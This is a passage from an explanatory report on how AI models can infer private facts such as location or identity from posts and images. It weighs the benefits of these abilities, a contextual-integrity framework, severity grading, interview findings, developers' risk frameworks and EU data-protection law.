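A third objection is that few people are worth targeting, but that number depends partly on the price, as the example shows. Lermen and colleagues expect governments to unmask dissidents and companies to link forum posts to customer records. These predictions are plausible, but they come without a count of cases in which someone has used a model this way. The argument is therefore a good reason to expect more exposure, but it doesn't show how much more harm has followed.

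To reduce the risk, Lermen and colleagues suggest that websites limit bulk downloads and that model providers watch for misuse. They are pessimistic about detecting misuse because much of it looks like ordinary summarizing and searching. Older protections such as *k*-anonymity, which makes each person's record match those of several others, were designed for tables, not free text.

### Benefits of the same abilities

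An assessment that counts only harms would favour removing abilities that some people need. Be My AI, which uses GPT-4V to describe the world to blind people, is the best-documented case. According to OpenAI, nearly 200 blind and low-vision people tested it from March to early August 2023. By September, 16,000 testers were requesting an average of 25,000 descriptions a day.

Testers wanted descriptions of the people around them, people in social media posts, and themselves. One was grateful for descriptions of relatives, including some who had died. The tool also made confident mistakes, such as telling a tester that a menu included an item that was not on it. Be My Eyes, the organization behind the tool, warned people not to rely on it for reading prescriptions or crossing the road.

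The benefits of an ability should also be compared with what people can already do without the model. Be My Eyes already connected blind people with human volunteers who could describe a picture, and it kept that option. The model's added benefit is therefore mostly that it is always available and that users need not show a private photo to a stranger. Many phones can already share their position, so a model that recognizes places could help emergency services find a lost hiker from a photo mainly when that fails. The benefit to journalists who verify images is clearer, because these images often come from strangers and lack location data.

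Developers can sometimes keep most of a benefit and remove much of the risk. For example, OpenAI's plan would have Be My AI describe faces without naming anyone. Blind people would still be unable to use it to recognize a friend across a room, which sighted people can do, and OpenAI hoped to find a way to allow this eventually. A tool that recognized only people who had agreed to it would be closer to ordinary sight than one that could name any passer-by.

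### Contextual integrity

Someone might object that an inference from a public post cannot violate privacy because the post was already public. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, first set out in 2004, offers a reply. On this view, privacy does not mean secrecy. It means that information moves in ways that fit the norms of the setting in which someone shared it. Those norms depend on five things:

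- whom the information is about
- who sends it
- who receives it
- what kind of information it is
- the terms on which it passes from one to the other, such as in confidence

A patient who tells a doctor about their depression expects the doctor to discuss it with a specialist. If the doctor tells the patient's employer, the same information has gone to the wrong person.

Inference is a harder case because the person never shared the fact. The commuter who complained about a hook turn never said which city they lived in. One solution is to treat the model's answer as a new flow of information and ask whether its recipient should have that kind of fact about that person. Someone who posts an anonymous Glassdoor review may well want their manager to read it, but a model that tells the manager who wrote it is giving that name to the wrong recipient.

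Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity explains why the same inference can be harmless in one setting and a violation in another, a difference that accuracy scores cannot measure. The theory is harder to turn into a test, because people disagree about norms and a model usually cannot verify who is asking or why. Norms also change. If models routinely identified writers, people might stop expecting anonymity, and identifying them would then no longer violate a standard based only on expectations. Nissenbaum therefore also asks whether a new practice serves the purposes of the setting. A forum for abuse survivors could not provide support if its members had to assume that anyone could identify them.

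### Grading how serious a clue is

*Rethinking Visual Privacy* tries to measure severity directly, by grading what a single image reveals. It sorts 22 kinds of clue into four levels:

| Level | What it contains | Examples | Points per clue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Facts that identify a person on their own | Recognizable face, passport number | 330 |
| 2 | Sensitive facts, or facts that identify someone with a little outside information | Full name, medical condition | 30 |
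| 3 | Facts that identify someone only in combination | Age, sex, occupation, clues to location | 5 |
| 4 | Usually harmless context | Belongings, home interior | 1 |

An image's score is the sum of its points, converted to a number between 0 and 1. The weights ensure that one clue from a more serious level outweighs any number of clues from less serious levels. For example, an image whose most serious clue is at level 2 scores at least 0.514, while an image with only level 3 and 4 clues always scores less than that.

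This rule conflicts with the framework's main idea that harmless facts become dangerous in combination. The framework's example is Sweeney's combination of postcode, birth date and sex. All three belong at level 3, so a picture that revealed them would score lower than one that showed only the name "John Smith", which thousands of people share. The levels also assume a typical adversary. A stalker already knows what the victim looks like, so revealing the view from her window could endanger her more than revealing her face, although the view ranks two levels lower.

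The researchers applied the framework to 6,736 images. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash labelled the clues, and a clue counted only if both models found it. In a check on 65 images, human annotators agreed with one another on 87.4% of the labels. Agreement was 94.5% at level 2 but only 80% at level 3, which concerns clues that matter in combination. The researchers tested eight models on grading the images. When given the framework's definitions, at least the leading models did fairly well, but the eight tended to underestimate the risk from combinations. Because the reference labels also came from models, part of the tested models' agreement with those labels may reflect shared assumptions.

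### What people think of these inferences

Severity also depends on what people fear. For *Through Their Eyes*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) interviewed 17 people in China about what models can infer from videos they post. Fourteen said models could infer location. One participant described being "dumbfounded" when a model recognized their street from a photo of a pigeon. Thirteen mentioned age or sex, and seven mentioned income, which several thought was difficult to infer without direct evidence. That matches the test results.

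The most common fear, which eight participants mentioned, was that someone could identify and then harass them. One worried that "ordinary people can also infer user information". Seven feared that companies or criminals would exploit the information. One worried about false inferences, such as a model concluding from a video of a landmark that they were a local Buddhist.

Ten participants limited what they filmed or posted, and seven blurred or otherwise edited their material. Several doubted that this would stop an advanced model, and two said it mainly gave them peace of mind. One pointed out that hiding every clue in a video several minutes long takes a lot of work. So hiding clues is still laborious, even though models have made finding them easier. Ten participants wanted platforms to detect sensitive details automatically.

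Eleven of the 17 participants were students, so the counts do not represent the public. The interviews also record what participants believed about models, and those beliefs may not always be accurate. For example, some suspected that a model had read their photo album or compared their posts across platforms. Still, the interviews are good evidence that people distinguish between kinds of inference. One participant found it useful when a model identified a place, while others found the same ability frightening when it revealed where they lived.

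### What developers' risk frameworks cover

Large developers publish frameworks stating which abilities they consider dangerous and what they will do when a model acquires one. These frameworks mostly concern disasters. The "dual-use capability assessment" for Grok 4.20 covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation. xAI measured manipulation with a game in which the model tries to get another model to say a secret word. The company reports no test of how well Grok infers facts about people, although Grok accepts images and can analyse videos posted on the social network X.

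OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks abilities that could cause severe harm, which it defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, OpenAI treats an ability as relevant only if the danger it poses is plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and either immediate or irreversible.

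Personal inference easily meets some of these criteria. Researchers have measured it many times, and nobody can undo the exposure of a home address or a person's sexual orientation. Whether it is novel depends on whether a large fall in cost counts as novelty. It does not meet the severity criterion, because it usually harms one person at a time. OpenAI dated this version of the framework April 15, 2025, the day before it released o3. Under the framework, OpenAI had no reason to treat that model's ability to work out where photos were taken as a danger to track.

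OpenAI (2026) announced a separate Frontier Governance Framework to meet new legal requirements in California and the EU. The risks it lists are cyberattacks, weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The EU's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI specifies the same four. The code also asks developers to consider risks to fundamental rights, which could include privacy, but it sets no threshold for personal inference. The frameworks that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta had in place in 2025 didn't set one either. Developers revise these frameworks often, so newer versions may differ.

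Reviews of the field have a similar focus. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) concentrates on risks that emerge from the most advanced models. The previous year's edition also covered privacy, which the 2026 report leaves to other bodies, such as a United Nations scientific panel.

Because of this narrow focus, no published threshold requires a developer to measure personal inference or to act on the result. The focus can be justified, since tracking every possible harm could distract a developer from the few that might kill thousands of people, and a company can handle privacy through its usage rules and legal department. Developers can still measure personal inference without being required to, as Anthropic did in 2026 when it tested whether models can find people from fragmentary information.

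*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) recommends that developers state the maximum risk they will accept, ideally as a probability and a severity. For location, a developer could commit to adding safeguards once a model with web search locates more than a certain share of private homes to within 500 metres. Writing such a threshold is easier than choosing the share, which requires a judgement about how many people would misuse the ability.

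### European law

European law treats some inferences as sensitive even if nobody stated the underlying fact. In case C-184/20, decided on August 1, 2022, the EU's Court of Justice considered a Lithuanian anti-corruption law that required certain officials to publish their spouse's or partner's name online. The court held that publishing the name counts as processing sensitive data under Article 9 of the GDPR because a reader could deduce someone's sexual orientation from it. Article 9 forbids such processing unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent.

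Under two later rulings, an inference can fall under Article 9 even if it is wrong, unintended or uncertain, which makes the principle more relevant to models. In a 2023 case about Meta, C-252/21, the court held that the prohibition applies whether or not the information revealed is correct, and whether or not the company was trying to obtain it. In a 2024 case about an online pharmacy, C-21/23, it held that customers' orders count as health data even if the medicine is only probably for the customer.

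The limits of the principle are less clear. If a model can infer a person's health or religion from almost any long text, a broad reading would make almost every long text sensitive, and ordinary services could hardly operate. A narrower reading would apply Article 9 only when someone draws the inference or is reasonably likely to. Accuracy tests would help decide such cases because they show which facts a given input can reveal.

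Since February 2, 2025, Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has banned systems that categorize individuals from their biometric data to infer their race, political opinions, trade union membership, religious or philosophical beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation. The ban has exceptions for labelling lawfully acquired datasets and for some police uses. A commercial service that guessed sexual orientation from faces, as Wang and Kosinski's classifier did, would clearly violate the ban.

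The ban leaves out most of the inferences researchers have tested. It does not cover guessing someone's religion from their comments, because written comments are not normally biometric data. It also does not cover inferring sex from a retina, which does use the body, because sex is not on the ban's list of traits. A general-purpose chatbot is harder to classify because the Act defines a biometric categorization system by its purpose, and a chatbot has many.

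The GDPR's impact assessments come closest to a general duty to assess personal inference. Article 35 requires an organization to complete one before it processes personal data in a way likely to create a high risk to people. Examples include large-scale use of sensitive data and automated profiling that leads to important decisions about someone. The assessment must describe the processing, explain why it is necessary and proportionate, evaluate the risks, and set out measures to reduce them. Accuracy tests and estimates of marginal risk would be useful evidence for it.

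Organizations do not have to publish these assessments, so a developer may have examined personal inference in one without outsiders knowing. The European Commission proposed amendments to both the GDPR and the AI Act in November 2025, so anyone relying on these rules should check the current text.

Both laws also mostly exempt private individuals. The GDPR does not apply to purely personal or household activities, and the AI Act's duties for users of AI systems exclude personal, non-professional use. A man who uses a chatbot to find his former partner's address may be committing a crime under stalking or harassment laws, but neither the GDPR nor the AI Act is designed to stop him. Privacy International finds gaps in accountability for models that identify where photos were taken and calls for consistent rules on assessing and reducing the risk.
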